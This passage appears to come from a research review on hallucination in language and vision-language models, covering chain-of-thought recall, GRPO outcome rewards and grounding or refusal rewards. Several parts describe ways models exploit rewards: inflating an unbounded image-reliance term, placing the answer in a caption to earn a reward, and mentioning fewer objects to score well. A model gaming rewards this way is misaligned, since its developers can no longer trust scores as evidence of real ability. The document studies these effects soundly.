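The lists may have revealed some answers. Gekhman and colleagues removed statements that linked the answer to the question, but deliberately kept other mentions of the answer. If a list included the right name in another context, the model could pick it from there. The result would still show recall, because the model had produced the name itself, but related facts would have helped less.

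The single-answer scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash also suggest that the buffer matters more than the researchers think. The last two rows come from a simulation that kept only certain chains.

| Condition | SimpleQA (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Filler in place of thinking | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Only chains that recall facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
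| Only chains whose facts are all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

Filler produced about three quarters of the gain from ordinary thinking on SimpleQA and nearly nine tenths on EntityQuestions. The researchers attribute most of the benefit of thinking to related facts, but they base this on pass@k, which counts a question as correct if any of k attempts is right. The content of the chain seems to add less when someone asks only once.

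### When the intermediate facts are wrong

Facts that a model recalls while thinking can be hallucinations. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 reasoning chains for each question and had a model with web search check every fact in them. On SimpleQA, chains whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for chains with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

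Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains for the same question. They plotted the success rate of chains with false facts against that of chains without them and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. A line through the origin with a slope of 1 would mean no difference between the two groups.

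This evidence is weaker than it appears. Some of the success rates come from as few as ten chains, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect. A false fact may also be a symptom of poor recall in that attempt rather than the cause of the wrong answer. Inserting false facts into otherwise good chains would test whether they cause wrong answers. The simulation in the table cannot settle this, because it only selects among chains the model already wrote. It also uses web search to decide which facts are true, so the improvement in the last row relies on information from outside the model.

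### Whether this carries over to pictures

Once the model has named what a photograph shows, the text results apply to questions about it. Thinking may then help the model recall that the Perito Moreno Glacier is in Argentina, just as it helps with the bassist. It is less clear whether thinking can recover the name itself. Training data commonly includes Wikipedia, and leading models have stored nearly all of the facts tested from it. But the link between an appearance and a rare name depends on captioned pictures, and there may be very few of them.

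When Nikandrou and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on cultural concepts, it named only 44.6% of them from pictures but gave an acceptable description of 90.5% from their names alone. Across models, the ability to describe a concept correlated only weakly with the ability to recognise it.

GPT-5.2's naming score of 44.6% measures how many links between pictures and names the model can use when asked directly, not how many it has stored. The model may have learned the appearance of some things it failed to name. In text, on Calderon and colleagues' benchmark, it could recall only 57% of the facts without thinking, though it had encoded 92%.

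The clues that Min and colleagues inserted into chains of thought are an image counterpart to factual priming. A clue placed just before the model's first wrong guess added 13.3 points, while a general description of the picture in the same place added only 2.1. Just after the wrong guess, a clue still added 7.2 points, but the description made no clear difference (−0.7 points). Models can therefore sometimes recover after writing a wrong name, provided that the text that follows points to the right one.

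Min and colleagues used only pictures that the model had named correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. They did not report how the same clues affect pictures it never named correctly, which would be the closest equivalent to Calderon and colleagues' comparison. If clues rarely helped with those pictures, that would suggest the links were missing, although a model can fail to produce a stored name in all eight attempts.

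The computational buffer may help less when the model recognises what is in the picture only in its later layers. Filler tokens go through the same layers in the same order, and their text doesn't depend on what the model has recognised, so they cannot carry that information back to the early layers as a written name can. If late recognition is the cause, a chain containing the name should help much more than filler of the same length. None of these studies made that comparison with pictures.

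### A test of what a model has stored about appearances

To settle whether thinking can recover names, researchers would need a measure of encoding for visual knowledge. The test could follow the one for text:

1. Take a picture that was probably in the training data, together with its original caption or surrounding text, and cut the text off just before the name. If the model completes the name in most of eight attempts without thinking, count the link as possibly encoded.
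2. Repeat this with a blank picture and with a picture of something similar, such as another Patagonian glacier. If the model still writes "Perito Moreno", the text gave the answer away and the item should be dropped.
3. Show the model new photographs of the same thing and ask for its name, with thinking off and then on, using the same weights.
4. Compare how often thinking corrects a failure when the link is encoded and when it is not.

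If thinking corrected about half of the failures with encoded links and a tenth of the others, the result for text would also hold for vision-language models. The share of failures with encoded links would then indicate how many failures thinking could correct. If few of the links behind the failures were encoded, the missing-knowledge view would be right about names, even though it is wrong about most Wikipedia facts.

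With images, unlike text, a model might memorise the caption of one photograph without learning what the glacier looks like from anywhere else. The first step of an encoding test should therefore include other views and slightly altered copies, to separate memory of a photograph from knowledge of what it shows. This requires the kind of near-duplicates that Zhou and colleagues removed from WorldVQA. Researchers would also need to know what was in the training data. Developers of leading models seldom disclose this, but large public collections could serve as a substitute.

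No study described here carries out all four steps, but several have tried parts of the problem. Some models can pass the yes-or-no recognition check by Vo and colleagues without being able to produce the name. This is a drawback when testing for linking failure, but it helps when testing for storage, because models can recognise answers they cannot recall. A model answering at random would pass the check's four questions one time in sixteen. Vo and colleagues chose this format because free answers can contain aliases, partial names and broader categories, which make them hard to grade. They caution that failing the test does not prove the subject is absent from the model's training or internal vectors.

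Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, tested models on a benchmark of 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images of subjects such as bird species, car models and aircraft. They separately tested whether the models' visual features alone could be used to sort the images into the right categories. If the features separate two species but the model confuses them in its answers, the error arises after the visual encoder.

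The researchers found weaknesses at every stage. With satellite and aerial images, the main problem was understanding the categories rather than telling the images apart. The classification test can show that a model's features would support a name, but not that the model has stored one, because the researchers supply the category labels. Some models that can both describe and draw had features that distinguished fine categories, yet their drawings of a named category often lacked its defining traits. Drawing tests the reverse link, from name to appearance, though a poor drawing may also reflect poor drawing ability.

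*Fine-R1* (He, Geng and Peng, 2026) came closest to studying thinking alongside a measure of stored knowledge. The researchers trained models to describe a bird, plant, car or similar subject, list the likely categories, compare them and then choose one. They trained first on only 404 written examples, then with reinforcement learning. They report that training did not substantially change the visual features or the models' knowledge of the categories, and conclude that the models had become better at using knowledge they already had.

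The model trained by He and colleagues improved on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 8.51% when it could choose from a list of names and by 23.75% when it had to produce the name itself. This difference fits a recall problem, because a list removes the need to retrieve the name. But the training also taught the model to answer with a specific category, and a model that used to say "flycatcher" would score higher just by attempting "Acadian flycatcher". He and colleagues did not sort the test categories by whether the original model had encoded the link between appearance and name, so their result cannot show how often thinking recovers a stored name rather than producing a better guess.

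## What reinforcement learning for correct answers changes

Unlike thinking, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so it could in principle add knowledge. But an outcome reward only scores answers the model produced, which limits the knowledge this training can add.

### One training step with four answers

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization. Suppose a developer trains a model on the photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier with the question "Which glacier is this?" One step goes as follows:

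1. The model writes a group of G responses, here four, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A grader gives each response a reward Rᵢ, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training software calculates each response's advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε), where μ is the group's average reward, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
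4. The software adjusts the weights to make every token of a response with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of a response with a negative advantage less likely.

If one of the four answers is right, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.433.

| Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Perito Moreno | 1 | +1.73 |
| Grey Glacier | 0 | −0.58 |
| Upsala Glacier | 0 | −0.58 |
| I can't tell | 0 | −0.58 |

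The response that admits not knowing gets the same negative advantage as the two that give false names. The correct response gets +1.73 whether the model recognised the glacier or picked one of four candidates at random. That advantage also applies to the response's whole chain of thought, including any sentence that describes a tour boat that isn't in the picture.

If all four answers are wrong, every reward is 0, so μ and σ are 0 and every advantage is 0 / ε = 0. The model therefore learns nothing from this step about which glacier the picture shows. Most versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, but that penalty only pulls it back towards that point. Some developers also reward correct formatting, which can make the rewards in an all-wrong group unequal, but then the model learns only about formatting.

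A group therefore has to contain both right and wrong answers for the model to learn from their correctness. If each response has a probability p of being right, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, give the chance of such a group as

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

For four responses, this is 68% when p is 0.25, about 4% when p is 0.01, and 0.04% when p is 0.0001. A model that has never linked the glacier's appearance to its name might produce the name that rarely, or never. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) proves a related result for a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, the expected change to its weights is zero, so it keeps giving that answer.

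An outcome reward can teach a model a name that it sometimes guesses. A model that chooses among four glaciers will name the right one about a quarter of the time, and if the photograph appears often enough in training, the rewards could store the name in its weights. The new information comes from the grader, which has the correct answer. But this works only for things in the training pictures, and a right-or-wrong grade provides at most one bit per response, so training the model directly on the correct name would be much more efficient.

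### Training on the wrong pictures

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, tested how much this kind of training depends on the images. Under their Hallucination-as-Cue framework, they trained Qwen2.5-VL models with GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and corrupted the training data in one of three ways. They replaced every diagram with a blank image, replaced it with a random diagram from the same dataset, or kept the diagram and deleted the text that gives the problem's conditions and question.

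The models had to invent what was missing, and their answers were occasionally right. They then took four benchmarks of visual mathematics with the proper images and text. These are their average scores:

| Training data | 3-billion-parameter model (%) | 7-billion-parameter model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Original problems | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Blank images | 42.3 | 53.2 |
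| Random images | 42.5 | 54.2 |
| Text removed | 42.3 | 53.5 |

Trained on corrupted data, the smaller model improved about half as much as usual. The larger one got nearly all of the usual improvement and did best after training on random images, though its 0.7-point lead may be due to chance. Accuracy also rose on Geometry3K's own training and test problems under all three kinds of corruption. The result held for two other training sets. When blank images replaced the pictures in MMR1-V0, a mixed set of 7,000 visual mathematics problems, the models kept 83% and 88% of the normal gain.

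Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the few responses that earned a reward. Some of them contained sound reasoning about the text, such as setting up the right equation, and the reward strengthened that reasoning along with the invented details. MathVerse groups problems by how much of the information is in the text. Ordinary training with the original diagrams raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 5.0 points on the problems with the most text, but by only 0.8 to 1.9 points on the rest. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better reasoning by the backbone.

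The trained models still needed images during testing. With blank test images, the average score of the normally trained 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.5% to 30.7%. The study shows that an outcome reward can reinforce invented visual details, and that higher scores on visual benchmarks are poor evidence that a model has learned to see better. It doesn't show that training on spoiled pictures makes a model hallucinate more, because it measured correct answers and did not count false statements.

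### When training teaches a model to look

Ye and colleagues repeated the test with three runs per condition and a direct measure of visual skill. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K with the real diagrams, or with written captions, plain grey images or nothing in place of the diagrams. Accuracy on new problems, shown with their diagrams, started at 17.5% and rose by 23.8 points after training with diagrams, 17.1 with captions, 13.7 with no image and 12.5 with grey images. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on grey images produced 78% of the gain from training with diagrams.

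To find out which skills had improved, they used plots of labelled points. In "cued readout" an arrow marks a point and the model reads its coordinate. In "find-and-bind" the question names a point, such as K8, and the model has to locate it first. In "discovery" the question gives only a relation, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate", and the model has to work out which point is meant. The plots came in pairs that differed in one visual fact. The researchers gave credit only if the model answered both correctly, so a model that ignored the image would get none.

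Training the smaller model on Geometry3K raised cued readout by 14.3 points with real diagrams and 13.8 points with grey images. The model's ability to locate a named point hardly changed. That ability got worse in two longer runs with real diagrams, in which the researchers also trained the vision encoder. The share of pairs with named points that the model solved fell from 45.5% to about 41%, even though benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%.

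*Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* covers five reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It reports that reinforcement learning with chains of thought can make a model easier to mislead with a false caption and make its answers less consistent with its reasoning. Benchmark scores can also hide these losses. In one example, a model's reasoning concludes that there is one curtain, but the model selects the correct answer, two, so an outcome reward would give the response full credit.

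Ye and colleagues then designed problems on which the same algorithm did teach a model to look at the image. They required that the model be unable to answer without the image, and that it get the problem right sometimes but not always, so that groups of sampled answers contain both right and wrong ones. They checked 2,880 questions about plots with 8 or 12 points by having Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each one 16 times with the image and 16 times without. Without the image it was right 0.3% of the time, and 92.9% of the questions met both conditions.

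After 100 steps of training on these questions, the model's accuracy at discovery rose from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots with 20 points, more than the training plots had. When the researchers hid the test images, accuracy fell to zero. Replacing the training images with grey ones removed almost all of the gain. Adding a caption that revealed the answer to the training prompts also removed much of it. The model earned just as much reward during training, but after 30 steps it had gained only 12.0 points on the test, compared with 32.3 when trained with the image alone.

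The encoder and adapter stayed frozen, so the backbone received the same visual tokens as before training but had learned to use them better. This matches what Shahgir and colleagues found when they trained a model to match squiggles, and it supports the view that some errors come from detail the model receives but doesn't use.

But the improvement didn't extend far. Accuracy at reading tables and marked plots in other visual formats changed by at most 5.3 points. Training only on the new problems also lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. A mixture with one third new problems avoided that loss and kept over 80% of the gain in discovery. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on photographs. Even if it does, it wouldn't teach the model names, because the labels the model had to report were printed on the plots.

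### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Many of them call this training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because software can check the answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that it doesn't add new abilities, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They argued that accuracy on a single attempt can't settle the matter, because a model might be able to solve a problem but seldom do so.

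They used pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over all problems. To estimate it with less noise, researchers usually collect n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k).

A made-up case with two problems shows why the choice of k matters. Before training, a model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and the other in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 30%, but its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

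Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. For the visual experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K and tested it on mathematics problems with pictures, leaving out multiple-choice questions because guesses often succeed on them. For each version, they also read the chains of thought for eight of the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain for seven of the eight.

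Later studies dispute the conclusion more than the pattern. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve others, so the overall pass@256 can fall even as the model learns to solve new problems. But 256 failures don't prove that the model couldn't solve a problem before training, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would still fail all 256 about 8% of the time.

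*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. The chance of completing a long solution correctly is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time finishes correctly in 11% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time does so in 60%. With longer solutions, the same improvement can take a model from almost never succeeding to succeeding often, without it learning any new kind of step.

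Studies of the models' internals also reach different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features related to reasoning that were absent early in training and present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent errors in arithmetic and concluded that training changed which outputs the models chose but not those representations. The two results concern different features and could both be right. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that training mostly improves how a model selects outputs on problems it can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its abilities.

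This dispute matters less for hallucination than it seems, because it concerns problems that a model can solve by reasoning. Better algebra learned on one problem can help a model solve another on which every early attempt failed. But names are conventions, so learning the names of a hundred other glaciers does not reveal what people call this one. Even if reinforcement learning does create new reasoning abilities, that is little reason to expect it to supply names the model doesn't know.

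*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning for correct answers helps when a model's most common answer is correct, but can destroy correct answers that the model gives only occasionally. In Min and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B gave some names in only some of its attempts. Such training could therefore make the model give those names more often or stop giving them.

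### Training a model to recall

Developers mostly use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used it on trivia to test whether a model could learn to recall more of what it already knows. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open text-only reasoning model from OpenAI, on questions from TriviaQA, without a search tool. An exact answer earned 1 point, a longer answer that contained the right one earned half a point, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

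For comparison, they also trained the original model to imitate its own reasoning chains that had led to correct answers. For the results in the table, a second model extracted a single answer from each response, and that answer counted as correct if it contained the expected one.

| Test | Before (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
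| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The paper also reports a much larger rise on TriviaQA, from 36.5% to 63.6%, when only exact matches count. Much of that gain must come from learning to give short answers, so the rise from 60.1% to 70.0% measures recall better.

The test questions were not in the training data, so the model had presumably learned most of the additional correct answers before reinforcement learning. It may have learned a few from the rewards, because different trivia questions often have the same answer. The gain on Natural Questions, which come from a different source, is less likely to reflect such overlap, but it is also less than half as large.

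On SimpleQA, the improvement was too small to rule out chance. The model answered so few of those questions correctly before training that it probably lacks most of the facts, which would leave little for better recall to improve. Min and colleagues' training also produced a small gain on WorldVQA.

Ma and Hewitt could not identify what had improved in the model's thinking. Its chains grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and often the trained model just gave the right answer earlier than the original had given a wrong one. Thinking still mattered, since the models they tested before training did 6.9 points worse on average when made to skip it. But Ma and Hewitt don't separate wrong answers from refusals. The reward gave the model no reason to decline, so it may now attempt questions it used to leave unanswered. If so, its false answers could have increased along with its correct ones.

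### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

In 2025, developers reported opposite results on text-only factual questions. DeepSeek found that its reasoning model R1 did better on SimpleQA than the model it came from, while OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, attributed the difference to how developers had trained the models. They compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. These are six of their twelve comparisons:

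| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA: before → after (%) | TriviaQA: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
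| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models that first learned to imitate written chains of thought and then went through reinforcement learning improved on both tests. Most of the others got worse on at least one. Yao and colleagues saw the weaker models repeat the same mistaken idea in new words, or give a final answer that didn't follow from their reasoning. These models' confidence had also become a poorer guide to their accuracy.

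These figures are only indirect evidence about hallucination, since they measure how often each model was right, not how often it said something false. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero can't have lost two thirds of its trivia knowledge, and some of its drop in accuracy probably comes from responses that never reached a usable answer. For Qwen3-32B, one of the four models that improved, the comparison is between the same weights with thinking on and off, so it doesn't measure the effect of training.

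Li and Ng came to a different conclusion about one of the same pairs. DeepSeek-R1, despite its full training, hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3 on three other benchmarks, which include questions built around popular misconceptions and a test of choosing the true answer from two. They examined 200 questions that only V3 had answered correctly and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. Because the sample excluded questions V3 got wrong, it can't show how often reasoning corrected V3's mistakes. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) consider the question still open for fully trained models.

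Newer studies that switch thinking on and off, or vary its amount, have more mixed results. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found that thinking corrected some of Qwen3 models' wrong answers on TriviaQA but overturned some right ones. In *HalluWorld* (2026), thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's hallucination rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions it could answer by reading the supplied context carefully, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about what would happen next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. *PhantomBench* (2026) found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others, but allowing a model to think more did not raise its rate, which suggests that something else about the models or their training explains the difference.

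The best current figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a text-only test of factual knowledge that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis updated in October 2026. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of, for example, declining to answer, when it doesn't give the correct one. The other figures in this table are calculated from the published scores and are accurate to within about a point.

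| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partly correct (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of any model tested, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, which gave no full answer to more than a third of the questions. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of 4%. These models ran at high or maximum effort, so models that reason heavily can still differ widely in how often they give false answers. The amount of effort made little difference to the top models. In September, for example, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up, on the previous version of the test.

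A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge or any reasoning. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in September, 1%, without reasoning. A model that small can't store many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

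## Reinforcement learning that rewards looking, accuracy or admitting ignorance

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so researchers have tried adding rewards for using the image, making true statements in the chain of thought, and admitting ignorance. Each has reduced some kind of hallucination. But a model can hallucinate less either by getting more answers right or by answering less often, and only the first could mean that it knows more.

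### Comparing the answer with and without the image

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, read 200 wrong answers from a small Qwen2.5-VL model trained with GRPO. In 67% of them, the model had misread the picture, for instance by attaching the label x to the wrong side of a figure. They concluded that the outcome reward gave the model no reason to base its answers on the image, so they added a term to the training objective and called the result PAPO. The term works as follows:

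1. The model writes a response o to the question q and the image I.
2. The software covers about 60% of the image's patches at random and calculates how likely the same response would be with this masked image.
3. It divides the first probability by the second: r = p(o | I, q) / p(o | I_masked, q).
4. It adds γ × (r − ln r − 1) to the objective, where γ is a small weight such as 0.01 or 0.02.

The expression in brackets is zero when masking makes no difference. If masking lowers the probability of "Perito Moreno" from 0.6 to 0.2, r is 3 and the expression is about 0.90. But "Grey Glacier" would also get 0.90 if its probability fell by the same factor, because the term measures how much the image influences a response, not whether the response is true. The outcome reward still has to distinguish the right name from the wrong one. PAPO can therefore make a model less likely to ignore the image,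 but a model that never learned the glacier's name could rely heavily on the image and still give the wrong name.

The term has no upper limit, so a model can increase it without improving. When Wang and colleagues raised γ from 0.02 to 0.04, the 3-billion-parameter model's average score dropped from 49.9% to 34.4%, below the 47.9% it reached with plain GRPO. A larger model collapsed at 0.02 and began putting unrelated words in its reasoning. Penalising randomness in the model's predictions, both with and without the mask, prevented the collapse at moderate weights.

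The paper reports relative improvements of 4.4% to 17.5% on benchmarks of mathematics, logic, counting and academic questions. Four of the five comparisons show gains of 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points. The fifth shows a gain of 8.2 points, but the training run it is compared with had collapsed. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, about three fifths of the average gain came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. A second reading of wrong answers found 30.5% fewer perception errors.

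Even the smaller gains may depend on the test. In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter PAPO model with their own GRPO model on eight benchmarks, taking one answer per question instead of averaging over eight answers. PAPO scored 44.7% and plain GRPO 45.5%. They were promoting a rival method, but they had no obvious reason to favour plain GRPO.

### Rewarding a fall in uncertainty

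Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VES-RFT*, reward the model when the image makes it more certain. For a decision Z, such as whether to answer yes or no to "Is there a boat in the image?", they measure

H(Z | q) − H(Z | I, q),

the model's uncertainty without the image minus its uncertainty with it. Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 50% without the photograph of the glacier and 90% with it. Its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a difference of 0.53 bits. It would fall by the same amount if the photograph made the model 90% sure of a boat that isn't there, so the total reward adds a score for correctness to the score for reduced uncertainty, with equal weight.

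Accuracy on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is present in an image, rose from 82.0% to 87.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 84.8% to 88.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Half of the objects it asks about are present, so a model can't raise its accuracy much just by answering "no" more often.

The gains on written descriptions are harder to interpret. The share of LLaVA's descriptions that contained an invented object fell by 12.8 points. According to the supplement to *VES-RFT*, the correctness score for a description in this test is 1 minus its hallucination rates, so a description that mentions no objects would get full marks. Some of the improvement could therefore come from mentioning fewer objects. The software checks only 80 everyday categories of object, such as bicycles and traffic lights. Both models surely knew what these look like before training, so the results don't measure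 missing knowledge.

### Writing a caption that another model can use

*Ground What You See* (Pan, Gan and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a plan and a caption before it reasons and answers. A separate text-only model then receives the caption and the question. The first model gets an extra reward only if the text-only model answers correctly.

If the question is "In which country is this?", a caption that names the Perito Moreno Glacier would help the text-only model, but "a wall of blue-white ice beside a lake" would not help much. This reward trains the model to write down names it recognises, so it could reduce linking failures as well as neglect, but it can't supply a name the model lacks. A model could also earn the reward by putting the answer in the caption. Miao and colleagues, who use a similar reward, withhold it when a checker finds the answer there. On WeMath, a mathematics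 benchmark, the model trained with their method made 39.2% fewer perception errors than the original model, while the one trained with plain GRPO made 7.6% fewer.

The table gives results from Pan and colleagues for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. VideoHallucer tests for hallucinations about videos, and MMVU has expert-level questions about videos.

| Training | POPE (%) | VideoHallucer (%) | MMVU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
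| None | 84.4 | 46.5 | 57.6 |
| Plain GRPO | 83.6 | 42.3 | 62.1 |
| New method without the caption reward | 86.6 | 48.6 | 63.3 |
| New method with the caption reward | 88.7 | 50.8 | 65.6 |

Plain GRPO improved the model's answers to expert questions but made it worse on both hallucination tests. The new method improved all three scores. The caption reward accounts for only about two points of each gain. The method also selects training questions that the model only sometimes gets right, and limits interference between training examples.

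MMVU comes closest to testing knowledge, but Pan and colleagues did not check which facts the model already had, and plain GRPO produced more than half the gain. On hard training questions, the caption reward rose slowly and stayed low. That would happen if the model could not describe what the question required, whether it misread the picture or had no name for what it saw.

### Rewarding true statements in the chain of thought

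Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained text-only models with a reward that also covers the chain of thought. GPT-4o-mini splits each chain of thought into single facts and checks them against passages from a knowledge base. The total reward is

R = r_format + r_correct + r_fact,

where r_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and −1 if not, and r_fact is the share of facts that the passages support. The middle term, r_correct, is 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.

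These values set a confidence target of two thirds. A model with a probability p of being right scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average by answering and 1 by refusing, so answering scores higher only when p is above two thirds. A model choosing among four equally likely glaciers, three of them in Argentina, should refuse to name the glacier but still name the country.

Ren and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on 300 SimpleQA questions, using several versions of the reward. The paper reports the shares of wrong answers and refusals, and the rest are correct answers.

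| Reward used in training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.7 | 78.0 | 20.3 |
| Format and true facts | 2.0 | 80.7 | 17.3 |
| Format and final answer | 2.0 | 60.7 | 37.3 |
| All three | 1.7 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
| All three, with refusals scored −1 | 1.0 | 78.7 | 20.3 |

The model answered five of the 300 questions correctly both before and after training. Wrong answers fell by 20.3 percentage points because refusals rose by the same amount. This makes the model more honest, but it isn't evidence that the model knows or recalls more.

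The reward for true facts, which gives *KnowRL* its name, contributed little to the improvement. With that reward and no score for the final answer, the model gave slightly more wrong answers than before. On a Chinese version of the test, adding the fact reward to the answer reward raised the share of wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%. When refusals were penalized as heavily as errors, almost all of the benefit disappeared, and refusals rose at first and then fell as the model learned to guess. The fact reward did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Without a score for the final answer, it gave the best results there, at 47.5% compared with 39.4% for the format reward alone.

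*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in Qwen3-8B, another text-only model. After training with a reward that favoured expressing uncertainty over a wrong answer, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, and its accuracy fell slightly.

Ren and colleagues name vision-language models as a direction for future work. Checking facts against text alone would not be enough for pictures. If a model described a photograph of Perito Moreno by saying "Grey Glacier is in Chile", a knowledge base would support that true statement and the model would earn the reward. The checker would also have to verify that the picture shows Grey Glacier, which requires the visual knowledge that the model may lack.

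### Leaving unreadable characters blank

Damaged documents provide a simpler test of admitting ignorance, because annotators can mark exactly what a reader can't see. For *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with 400 test items on identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents, and blurred or covered some of the characters. In an example from the published version, a food label gives the carbohydrate content as "5", a hidden digit and ".1g". Qwen2-VL-7B answered "54.1g", while the trained model marked the second digit as hidden.

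The reward depends on how readable each character is. The model should copy clear characters, copy partly hidden ones if a person could still recognise them but mark them as damaged, and leave a space for the rest. The software compares the model's output with the reference using

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text),

where the edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. It calculates this separately for clear characters, unclear characters and the final answer, and combines the three in a weighted sum. The full reward also depends on counts of elements in the output. A model that guesses a hidden digit loses part of the reward, so the training works against both guessing and reliance on the language prior.

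He, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on written examples and then used GRPO. These are the average scores on the benchmark:

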